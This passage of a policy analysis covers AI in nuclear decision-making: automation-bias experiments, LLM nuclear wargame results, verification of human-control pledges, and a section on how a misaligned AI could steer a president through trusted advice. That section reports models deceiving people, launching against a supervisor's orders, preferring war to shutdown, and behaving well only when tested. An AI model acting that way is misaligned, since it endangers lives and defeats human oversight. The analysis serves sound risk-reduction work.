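| Switched to follow wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials analyzed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all trials analyzed | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to follow bad advice. They were also better at the task, which would make them harder to mislead, but the difference remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. The cadets also paid more attention to an adviser's record. They changed 8.5 percent of their answers for well-tested advisers and 4.6 percent for those still in testing, while the civilians barely distinguished between them. Training may explain this, but the experiment couldn't show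 that it does, and West Point's selection of students may also be a cause.

The last row probably overstates how much people distrusted the AI. Kahn and colleagues concede that some participants may have kept their answers because they trusted their own judgment. The count also seems to include people whose first answer was already right. Civilians should have had about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice in total (702 people, five rounds each, with AI advice in four of nine conditions). The reported count is 1,592 trials, so the analysis apparently included rounds in which the person and the AI agreed. This would also make the figures for wrong advice somewhat too low.

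The cadets' results are encouraging evidence that a military can reduce automation bias. However, the cadets were students looking at airplanes, and their mistakes had no consequences. They could check the AI against a picture, whereas an officer reading a summary of intercepted messages may have nothing comparable. The experiment also tested only errors of commission. Neither study included people who work with nuclear weapons, and the results may not carry over to a president, who has far less practice with warning data than the officers do.

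### What haste does to checking

The effect of time pressure is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose advice is wrong 2 percent of the time and staff catch 80 percent of the errors. The leader then receives wrong advice 0.4 percent of the time. If haste reduces the share of errors caught to 30 percent, wrong advice gets through 1.4 percent of the time. The formula is:

wrong advice that gets through = share of advice that is wrong × share of errors that people miss

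| Software and checking | Advice that is wrong | Errors caught | Wrong advice that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original software, careful checking | 2% | 80% | 0.4% |
| Original software, hasty checking | 2% | 30% | 1.4% |
| Better software, careful checking | 1% | 80% | 0.2% |
| Better software, hasty checking | 1% | 30% | 0.7% |

The better software makes half as many mistakes, but with hasty checking it misleads the leader more often than the original software did with careful checking. A government could easily end up checking hastily, since people check a reliable program less and its speed encourages everyone to move faster.

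The risk also builds up over several tasks. Suppose AI produces the summary, the options, the ranking and the forecast of the enemy's response. If errors in one task are unrelated to errors in another, at least one error gets through about 1.6 percent of the time with careful checking and about 5.5 percent with hasty checking. In practice the errors would be related. A summary that wrongly described an exercise as preparation for war would distort the other three, and their agreement might look like confirmation.

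In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. That fits the idea that people rely more on advice when a task gets harder, but those rounds also hid more of the airplane, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure.

### When the advice is accurate

Even perfect checking would ensure only that the leader's information was true. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that accurate information can also contribute to a nuclear war. Paul Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Lin wrote the 2025 analysis. They begin with psychic numbing, in which people's feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims. A leader can know that a million people would die without grasping what that means. Attention is also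 limited, so an urgent goal such as saving troops can distract a leader from larger but more distant harms, such as famine after a nuclear war.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 American adults. In one, participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran, which they could continue or end sooner, without further American deaths, by dropping a nuclear weapon on a city. Of those told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent preferred it to the ground war. Among those told it would kill 2 million, the share was only four percentage points lower, at 27.6 percent.

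The participants later saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, so the comparison made people notice the difference in deaths. But support for using a nuclear weapon at all rose to 40 percent, mostly for the smaller strike, which now looked moderate. Part of the change may have come from asking people a second time, and presidents might respond differently from members of the public taking a survey. Still, the effect is large, and it occurred without anyone giving the participants false information.

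This result matters for software that drafts options. A planner or a misaligned AI that wanted a president to approve a small nuclear strike could list a much larger one beside it, without misstating any number in the briefing. Slovic and Lin worry about a Pentagon review that aims to give the president more nuclear options in a crisis, and AI would make those options easier to produce.

Slovic and Lin also expect AI to deliver warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can absorb them. In their example, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official takes the ambiguous movement as a possible sign of hostile preparations. A more accurate model wouldn't help, because the detection was already correct. They conclude that institutions need guardrails that protect leaders from their own worst impulses, even when AI output adds to the pressure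 to act.

The surveys support the argument's claims about psychology better than its claims about AI, because the participants did not use AI. Psychic numbing is much older than computers, and generals could overload a president with information without them. Slovic and Lin reasonably predict that AI will make this worse, but that depends on how governments use it, since a program could send the president every alert or hold most of them back.

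### The case for AI advice

Human advisers are the realistic alternative to AI, and they make mistakes too. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that tired, angry or undertrained people make errors that cost lives in war. Advisers also flatter their leaders and defend their own service's plans. An AI might tell Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin something that no general would dare say, although someone could also train it to please them.

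Horowitz also argues that AI could slow a decision down. He draws on Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1 thinking, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Time pressure pushes people toward System 1. If software detects a launch sooner, the leader may have more time to deliberate. AI advice could also help, since a program that takes seconds to find the weakest evidence in a briefing, or to draft three responses that don't involve nuclear weapons, would give a president more to consider without taking much time. The survey on Iran offers some support for this, since a simple comparison turned most supporters of the deadlier strike against it.

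It is less certain whether governments would use AI this way. Horowitz expects militaries to be careful because they want their systems to work and don't want to lose control of their most destructive weapons. He thinks trust in a new technology tends to start too high, fall too low after failures, and eventually match what the technology can do. This is reassuring about the long run, but a nuclear crisis could come while trust was still too high. He adds that governments confident that their forces would survive a first strike have less reason to take risks with AI. The United States, for example, has less need for a quick recommendation because its submarines could survive such a strike.

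Lin's analysis is more useful for deciding what to allow, because he judges each use separately. He considers a use of AI less risky if mistakes would have small consequences, if businesses already do something similar, and if people have time to review the output and can check it against a clear correct answer. It also helps if the rest of the system works without the AI and if something else can limit the damage when the AI fails. The more of these conditions a use meets, the stronger the case for it. Predicting which missile parts need replacing meets most of them. Lin is much more wary of using AI to recommend actions or judge an enemy's intent.

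Two of his conditions, time to review and a clear truth, separate the four advisory tasks fairly well:

| Task | Time to review the output | Something to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing intelligence | Days in a slow crisis, minutes in a missile attack | The original reports |
| Drafting options | Months in peacetime, much less in a crisis | Partly: staff can check that a plan would work, but not that the list is complete |
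| Ranking options | Usually little, because the ranking comes last | Nothing, because the order depends on values |
| Estimating the enemy's response | Varies with the crisis | Nothing until the enemy responds |

AI is easiest to justify for summaries in a slow crisis and for options that people review in peacetime. It is hardest to justify for a ranking or forecast that reaches a president during an attack, when people would also be most tempted to use it. Models have improved greatly since Lin wrote, and their forecasts may now be better than many human advisers'. But a president would still have no way to tell a good forecast from a bad one in the time available.

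His condition that the rest of the system must work without the AI requires an agency to keep enough people who know how to do the job themselves. An agency that had cut its staff from two thousand to twenty would not meet it. The condition also protects against a misaligned AI, because officials who suspected the software of misleading them could switch it off and still advise the president.

Lin thinks AI could also strengthen human control, for example by flagging signs that someone with access to nuclear weapons has become unreliable, or by identifying people trying to enter a secure area. These uses would help keep the wrong people away from the weapons, but would not improve the advice a president receives.

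The existing commitments do not distinguish between uses of AI by how well people can check the output. The 2022 promise applies equally to a summary that staff have days to check and a forecast that nobody can check, as long as both are critical to informing the decision.

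## How AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises

A leader under attack would have no time to check whether an AI's advice was good, so the AI has to be tested beforehand. Since 2024, researchers have placed large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in simulated crises and recorded their choices. Some of the results are alarming, and in the best-known study nearly every game involved the use of nuclear weapons. But a model that launches almost every time in one experiment may almost never recommend a nuclear strike in another, and much of the difference comes from the rules of each experiment.

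### The 2024 experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), models including early versions of ChatGPT and Claude ran the military and foreign policy of invented nations. They could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all of the models escalated early in the game, although peaceful moves were more common than aggressive ones. Most of the models also produced rare outbursts of violent or nuclear escalation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes the escalation as sudden, with no reliable pattern.

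Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave AI models and human experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. Models and experts agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest, in ways that varied by model. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers had them write out a discussion among the players or just name the team's actions. Telling a model about the players' backgrounds and preferences did not make it imitate them properly.

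These models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models behave. The comparison with people is still valuable because none of the later experiments described here compares models with people.

### Payne's tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), published in February, is the study behind most of the headlines. It set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other in pairs, as leaders of two nuclear-armed states that resembled the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

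Every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities, with sanctions, conventional war and tactical nuclear strikes in between. The player who escalated further gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Nuclear-level moves carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that escalated the action by up to three steps. The opponent saw the result but didn't know it was an accident.

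At least one side crossed the threshold Payne labels tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games, and at least one side reached the level of threatening the other's cities in 16. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it crossed each threshold.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
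| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (one game, by choice) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (two games, by accident) |

The figures for tactical use may be somewhat too high, because Payne counts every step from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two that are only threats to destroy cities. A player who jumped straight to one of these threats would be counted as having used a nuclear weapon, even if they had not fired one.

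The AI models never used any of the eight options for making concessions, even when they were losing. The most accommodating action they took was returning to the positions held before the crisis, which made up 6.9 percent of all actions. When one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

GPT-5.2's behavior varied the most between games. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with a deadline. When it played against itself without a deadline, neither copy went further in 40 turns than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

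### Tests since then

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked eight models for advice instead of staging a contest. Two specialists in international relations wrote the 151 scenarios, about half of which were crises. In a crisis, the model could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional or nuclear force, or using it. The researchers varied the country receiving the advice and asked each question five times, with the options in a different order each time. They collected about 380,000 answers.

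Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its crisis answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of the crisis questions, and for 24 percent it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

The contrast with Payne's 95 percent is partly arithmetic. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 choices between them. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one nuclear strike in a game would be:

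1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

A model that rarely recommends nuclear use in any one answer could still recommend it at some point in a long crisis if officials consulted it repeatedly. The choices in a real crisis aren't independent, since one strike makes another more likely.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a much starker choice. The model advises a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest over a resource. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, so launching them wins the game with no risk of retaliation. Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians. He ran each model 30 times in each of four languages, with Alpha losing, level or far ahead.

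Five of the models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs even when Alpha was already winning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of those runs when prompted in English and in none when prompted in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to do all the analysis in English, the model's launch rate rose to 93 percent. When the added instruction was to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 percent. An official might include an instruction about language without expecting it to affect the advice.

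In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (September 2026), League and Dawson reported games in which AI models played two nuclear-armed neighbors with a border dispute. The models set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. They avoided war again after League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only when that side was given the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they stress that they can't tell whether the lack of assigned goals or the free-form moves explain why their early games were calmer than Payne's.

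Jensen and colleagues, Touchent, and Payne tested only models from before the second half of 2026. Tests of newer models are scarce, and neither of the two available involves a full nuclear crisis. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a test in which models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had to find people and targets in drone and satellite images. The models usually complied and often targeted civilians. Those that refused complied once the testers convinced them it was a game.

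The other test is informal and was published on a personal blog. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. When it played the United States against China, it struck in 10 of 12 runs, and with the roles reversed it never did. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 didn't show this pattern. The question doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but the results suggest that the country named in a question can still change a recent model's advice.

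### What drives the results

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, which makes it possible to hold the model constant and compare the rules.

| Experiment | Set-up | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses, with no score | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Compete for territory for up to 40 turns | 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, deadline | Compete for territory with 12 to 20 turns to win | 8 of 8 games |
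| Touchent | Win a final round in which launching is safe and decisive | 93–100% of runs |

The rows use different units, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the results vary far more than the units could explain. The scoring probably matters a great deal. In Payne's game, a player who answered a tactical nuclear strike with conventional force lost ground, and millions of deaths carried no penalty in themselves. In Touchent's game, restraint could only reduce the chance of winning. A model that launches under such rules may be making the correct move.

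The wording of the scenarios also encourages nuclear escalation. In one of Payne's deadline scenarios, the players are told that the side that strikes first will probably survive and that success requires "decisive nuclear action". In another, the government's leaders will be executed if their side loses. Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario. GPT-5.2 may have been responding to the lack of time, the threat of destruction, or both.

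Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that training data is one cause of the models' behavior. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and covers much less about how to accept a defeat or end a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, to make their threats believable, and keep their doubts private, so a model trained on public documents would learn the threats but not the doubts.

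This explanation fits the players' refusal to make concessions, and the frequent nuclear threats in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, where no score rewarded threats. It doesn't explain why the same models so rarely recommended nuclear use there. The training texts may make a model quick to threaten, while the scoring and the objective may determine whether it goes further. Behavior also depends on the model. Under the same rules in Touchent's study, with the two sides level and the game in English, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched and GPT-5.2 always did.

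The models may well detect that these games are simulations in which nobody dies. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because some models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. Models might be more careful in a real crisis, but officials shouldn't count on it, because nuclear staffs practice constantly and a model that had helped with a hundred exercises might mistake a real crisis for another exercise.

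### What they say about advice to a real leader

"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). He is concerned instead that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions.

His 95 percent is a poor estimate of how often a model would advise a president to use nuclear weapons, because it is a share of games, and his models were players trying to win rather than advisers. He also has no human players for comparison. He cites the 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than experts, but that study found that models and experts agreed on about half of the actions, and that their differences depended on the model and the set-up. Panda and Reddie add that games between models provide data about models, not about how human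 leaders would behave.

However, some of the artificial conditions have real counterparts. League and Dawson's players turned to nuclear weapons after one side received an objective, and a government in a crisis always has one. A president who asks how to make an enemy withdraw within 48 hours gives the model both an objective and a deadline. The same model might give calmer advice if the president asked for options without specifying the result.

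AI models' tendency to recommend nuclear threats may be more dangerous in practice than their rare recommendations to launch. A president would probably scrutinize advice to use a nuclear weapon, but advice to threaten its use sounds moderate by comparison. If the other side is using a model that recommends responding with threats, both countries could move closer to war without either leader having been advised to fight.

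The advice also varies with the country being advised. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this variation may be sensible, since countries have different forces and doctrines, and models advising China often mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. It is harder to defend a model that gives opposite recommendations when asked the same question again. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) cautions against treating the scores as a ranking of models' fitness to support nuclear decisions.

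Military planners might also use wargames played by models as a source of advice. For example, a planner could run a thousand games to estimate how an enemy would respond to a strike, then report the average to a general. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no such game should inform planning or crisis response without a safety case, a documented argument that the use is safe, and that outsiders must be able to audit it. One of his objections is that the same model may both play the countries and determine the results of their moves. An error in how the model represents war would then affect both the moves and the results, so the game would seem to confirm the error.

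### What a misaligned AI would need

A model that uses nuclear weapons in a game that rewards it for doing so is following the rules, so most of these results aren't evidence of misalignment. Other findings do hint at it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes simulations in which models deceived people without being told to and launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. In a hypothetical question posed by the blogger Fitoussi, xAI's model Grok preferred getting its country into a war to being switched off, although its answer can't show what a deployed system would do. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into real computer systems without permission during tests.

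A misaligned AI would need quite different things on the two paths to a nuclear launch:

| | Direct path | Indirect path |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Launch authority, or access to the codes and networks that carry a launch order | A trusted place among the systems that summarize, assess or recommend |
| What it has to produce | An order that passes authentication | Reports and advice that people accept |
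| People in its way | The officers and crews who check codes and turn keys, unless a government has automated their work | The staff who review its output, other advisers and the leader |
| Opportunity | Any time after it gains access | Mainly a crisis, when leaders already fear an attack |

An AI without launch authority that tried to launch nuclear weapons itself would have to break into closely guarded networks, obtain or forge the codes for a valid message, and get that message to crews who compare it with codes in a safe. AI is getting better at breaking into computers, so these defenses will need regular testing. But a failed attempt at any stage could leave evidence of an intrusion, and officials would then know that something was trying to launch the weapons.

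On the indirect path, a government would itself install the AI, give it secret information and ask for its advice. The president has the launch codes, so the AI would only need to influence a decision. It could build a record of good advice honestly over years, then give one misleading report at a moment when that report could change the decision. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, would make people more likely to believe it.

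An AI advising officers could contribute to a nuclear war without wanting one, as a side effect of pursuing another aim. If its training had rewarded advice that officers rated as decisive, and it had learned to seek those ratings instead of giving the most accurate advice, it might consistently play down reasons to wait. An AI trying to avoid replacement might exaggerate a threat that only it could track. Testers who looked only for hostile intentions could miss both problems.

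An AI that acts indirectly, by advising a leader, can't be sure of the result, because the leader might ignore the advice or choose a blockade. This would make advice an unreliable method for an AI that specifically aimed to cause a nuclear war. The unreliability wouldn't matter to an AI with some other aim, which could still contribute to a nuclear war.

### Why error and steering would look alike

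A model might leave a scheduled military exercise out of its summary because it mistakenly judged the exercise irrelevant, or because it was trying to make the president more worried. The officer reading the summary could not tell which from the text alone.

Asking a model for its reasons might not reveal why it acted, because a deceptive model would also offer a plausible explanation. Even an honest model's written reasoning is hard to interpret. In Touchent's English-language runs with Alpha far ahead, Claude Sonnet launched 8 percent of the time when it used moral language and 65 percent when it didn't. But the model produces its reasoning and decision together, so Touchent couldn't show that the reasoning caused the decision.

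Because the models' recommendations are unstable, an AI that was trying to steer a decision would be harder to detect. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 switched between nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations on 42 percent of the crisis questions. One unusually aggressive answer from such a model would not seem suspicious, and a pattern would appear only over many answers. A president in a crisis would have only one or a few. If an honest model recommended a nuclear threat 15 percent of the time and a biased one 25 percent, testers would need about 250 answers from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

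Testers can easily collect 250 answers in peacetime. That would expose a constant bias, but not a model that behaved well whenever it recognized a test. GPT-5.2's change in behavior between open-ended games and games with deadlines is a milder form of this problem. As far as anyone knows, this shift involved no deception, but testers who used only open-ended games would have called the model restrained.

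An officer on duty who receives a doubtful report should look for independent evidence, whether the cause is an ordinary error or the system steering people. The cause matters a great deal afterwards, because engineers can correct an ordinary error and put the system back to work, but if the system had been steering people, they would have to distrust its other reports too, including the ones that turned out to be right.

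### What stands in the way

Several people stand between an AI's advice and a launch. Analysts and senior officers would normally see an assessment before the president does, and any of them might know something the model missed or left out. Launch crews don't check the advice behind an order, so the useful safeguards come before the decision. These safeguards are strongest in a crisis that lasts for days.

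Leaders have also rejected aggressive advice from people they had good reason to take seriously. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged John F. Kennedy to bomb Cuba, but he chose a naval blockade. Payne notes that the recorded meetings of Kennedy's advisers ran to 43 hours, far longer than a president would have after a missile warning. Payne also suggests that fear restrained Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and that AI models may not share that fear. If AI only gave advice, a person who felt that fear would still make the decision, which is a good reason to limit AI to an advisory role.

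No public evidence shows a language model advising anyone on the use of nuclear weapons. FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* mentions AI in maintaining the US stockpile and in some parts of the command system, but these programs could be much narrower than language models. However, the models in the experiments are already in or close to military use. Axios reports that the US military used Claude during its January 2026 raid to capture Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, and that xAI has agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems. An officer who already uses a model for conventional planning could ask it about nuclear weapons even if no one had approved it for that purpose.

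## Defining and checking human control

Other countries could not tell if an officer asked a chatbot about a nuclear strike, and most other ways of breaking a promise of human control would be just as hard to detect. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad political principle of human control into operational safeguards. Several proposals try to do this, but few would let one country verify another's compliance.

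### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Arms control treaties have mostly limited things that inspectors can count. Under New START, the last treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and count its warheads. The treaty expired in February 2026, but countries could still check similar limits by counting. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) proposes that the five recognized nuclear powers freeze their numbers of strategic launchers, a limit they could check largely from a distance with their own intelligence.

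Digital capabilities are much harder to count, as Williams points out. A government could delete a program in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a drive. Inspectors could record a file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and use it later to check for changes. But the hash wouldn't show that the military was running that file and no other, and every routine update would change it. Even confirming that the military was running the right file would prove little if the file contained a general language model, because the same model can sort maintenance records or recommend a strike, depending on the prompt.

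Nuclear powers are unlikely to let rivals examine their command software, since inspectors could also look for ways to break in. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that countries may have no means of verifying that people control each other's nuclear weapons.

Checking what the people do is also hard. A log can show that an officer approved a report, but not whether the officer thought about it. Suppose the software is wrong once in 1,000 reports. Over 100 reports, an officer who catches every error and one who approves everything unread would have identical records about 90 percent of the time, because there would usually be no error to catch. A government can find out more by planting false reports in exercises. If it planted 20, careful staff who catch 80 percent of errors would catch about 16, while hurried staff who catch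 30 percent would catch about six. But no government would want to share such results with a rival, because they would reveal how easily its officers could be fooled.

Some newer agreements limit behavior rather than numbers of weapons. Williams cites a 2022 American promise not to test a type of anti-satellite missile. The promise became a UN resolution supported by 154 states, and it is fairly easy to check because a missile that destroys a satellite leaves debris in orbit. A breach of human control would rarely be as visible, so the proposals rely mainly on what a state checks for itself and chooses to publish.

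| Proposal | What a state would do | What others could observe | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe review | Have independent experts look for weaknesses in its nuclear forces | That a review took place, and any public summary | Low if the findings stay classified |
| Definition of "critical" actions | List the steps that need a person, and what that person must be able to do | The list, but not whether the state follows it | Moderate, because a detailed list describes the command system |
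| Ban on AI in named functions | Keep AI out of certain jobs, such as choosing targets | The rule, and perhaps contracts that break it | Low for the rule, high for inspections |
| AI-free warning channel | Keep one kind of sensor separate from any AI | Only the announcement | Low unless the state names the channel |
| Minimum decision time | Wait before launching, or make a quick launch physically impossible | Physical changes to missiles, but not a waiting rule | Low for software, but an enemy learns how long it has |
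| Test standards | Test AI against published requirements, and again after updates | The standards, and perhaps summary results | Moderate, because exact thresholds help an enemy |
| Incident notification | Tell other states when an AI system fails dangerously | The messages it sends | High if it has to explain the fault |
| US-Chinese limits on AI cyberattacks | Require a person to authorize any attack on the other's nuclear command | The attack, if the victim detects it, but not who authorized it | Low until the two sides dispute an attack |

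### Fail-safe reviews

A system is fail-safe if part of it can break without causing a catastrophe. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025), a European Leadership Network brief, traces the nuclear use of the term to a 1958 Air Force memorandum. The memorandum described a plan under which bombers could take off on a warning but would continue to their targets only on a specific order. A fail-safe review checks whether such protections still work.

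Berghofer knows of only two comprehensive reviews, both American and required by Congress. An independent commission carried out the first from 1990 to 1992, examining whether the command system could prevent an unauthorized launch and still carry out an authorized one. As a result, the Navy added coded control devices to its Trident submarine missiles in the late 1990s. Congress ordered the second review in the defense act for fiscal 2022 because of new threats in cyberspace, space and information warfare. For both, Congress wanted reviewers who could see classified information but did not work for the organizations that run the weapons.

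The Biden administration finished the second review shortly before it left office. When Berghofer wrote in October 2025, the Trump administration had said nothing in public about the findings or what it would do with them, and she assumed that nobody had briefed Congress. The first review led to new hardware on missiles, which is more than any international promise of human control is known to have achieved. Outsiders can't tell whether the second review had any effect.

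In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for new reviews, covering AI, in every country with nuclear weapons. It argued that the people who build the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand the models. AI also acts across many systems, so reviewers who examined each piece of equipment separately could miss the problems it causes.

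The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) says reviewers should check whether someone could corrupt the AI's data or output, whether it is clear who is responsible, and whether people can still interrupt or override an automated process. Reviewers would have to repeat these checks as the technology changed. They could also check whether any two sensors depend on the same model, and test whether a model misleads its users when it appears to have a reason to. Such reviews are better suited than the other proposals to finding a misaligned AI, because they would give experts access to the system itself.

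Other countries would see little of this, but most states could publish more than they do now. France's public Defense Code describes the country's separate security chain, and the government reports to Parliament on these controls. Britain has no single equivalent document. Berghofer suggests the Ministry of Defence could say more about the little-known group that monitors weaknesses in the British deterrent, though she concedes that Russia and China might not reciprocate.

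### Agreeing on what the words mean

No state has fully explained which actions are "critical to informing and executing" a nuclear decision, according to Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. Even the meaning of "nuclear command, control and communications" varies. In China it mainly refers to software for technical command systems, while the American definition covers everything from monitoring threats to directing the forces. Both countries could promise human control over these systems while meaning different parts of the launch chain.

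Shanahan (2026), in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, distinguishes command and control, the exercise of authority over the forces, from the hardware and software that make it possible. He thinks advanced AI has made this distinction more important because it can affect the two in very different ways. The Lima sentence concerns only authority. Shanahan believes the greatest risks may come from AI changing what commanders believe and how fast they have to act, so a definition limited to authority would leave out most of his concerns.

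"Human in the loop" had a stricter meaning in older practice. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* explains that the phrase has historically meant a person who verifies and analyzes what the warning systems report, deals with technical problems, and makes the launch decision. Similarly, the European Leadership Network says that decision-makers must, at a minimum, know when an assessment came from AI, be able to challenge its assumptions and its confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

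These conditions would change how the 2022 promise applies to a false report of forty incoming missiles. Under the present wording, an analyst who could formally reject the report would count as a human in the loop, even with no other data and only seconds to review it. Under the stricter conditions, the government would break its promise by giving the analyst so little data and time, even before any launch.

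A commitment could define "critical" actions by their consequences. An action might count as critical if an error in it could change what the leader believes, or which options the leader sees, before anyone was likely to notice the error. This definition would cover software that discards sensor readings as noise and software that summarizes intelligence in a crisis, but not most programs that predict when a missile part will wear out. Officials would have to judge each program and would get some wrong, but they could no longer exempt a program just by calling it routine.

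A state can publish a definition like this without describing its equipment. Su and colleagues note that India has published an outline of its nuclear command, in which a political council authorizes use and an executive council provides information for the decision. Russia's published doctrine mentions the receipt of data on missile launches. Other countries could compare such documents and ask about the differences, but they couldn't check whether anyone followed the documents.

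The United States and China have made a small start unofficially, through meetings of experts that the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened since 2019. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* is the American half of a pair that should help each side understand what the other means. CNAS (2026) calls for official talks on AI in nuclear operations to move down from the leaders to working-level experts. These experts could exchange information without negotiating. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* suggests that each side simply describe how it identifies and handles a particular danger, and keep the other up to date. This would be easier to start than a treaty because neither side would have to accept a limit first.

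### Keeping AI out of particular jobs

Kimball argues that AI used for early warning should be physically disconnected from launch authority, and that AI should not select nuclear targets in peacetime plans or during a war. He also wants automated "firebreaks" that block any step toward nuclear use without human approval.

Physical separation protects well against the direct path. A program with no connection to the launch system can't send an order through it, whatever its aims, and a state's own inspectors can check for connections more easily than they can predict what a model will do. But a person can still pass a false warning to the president. The ban on choosing targets would do more against the indirect path, because it would keep AI from shaping the list of strikes a president sees.

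Such a ban would be hard to apply in borderline cases. An intelligence office can call a program that ranks enemy bases by importance analysis, but if a planner copies the top ten into a strike plan, the program has in effect chosen the targets. The ban would have to cover how planners use the output, whatever the program is called. Kimball also quotes the head of Strategic Command, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. A broad ban on AI in nuclear operations would therefore mean removing tools that people already use.

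Other countries could read the rule and look for contracts, job advertisements or budget lines that contradicted it. This would be more likely to expose a large program than a planner using a general AI model already installed for other work. Kimball's remaining suggestion is that nuclear-armed states regularly report their use of AI in nuclear command to a standing group of government experts. This would go further than the voluntary reporting in resolution 80/23 and might help a little. The Arms Control Association has also called for independent audits, but auditors would need access to secret systems, so each state would probably insist on choosing its own auditors.

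### A warning channel without AI, and time to use it

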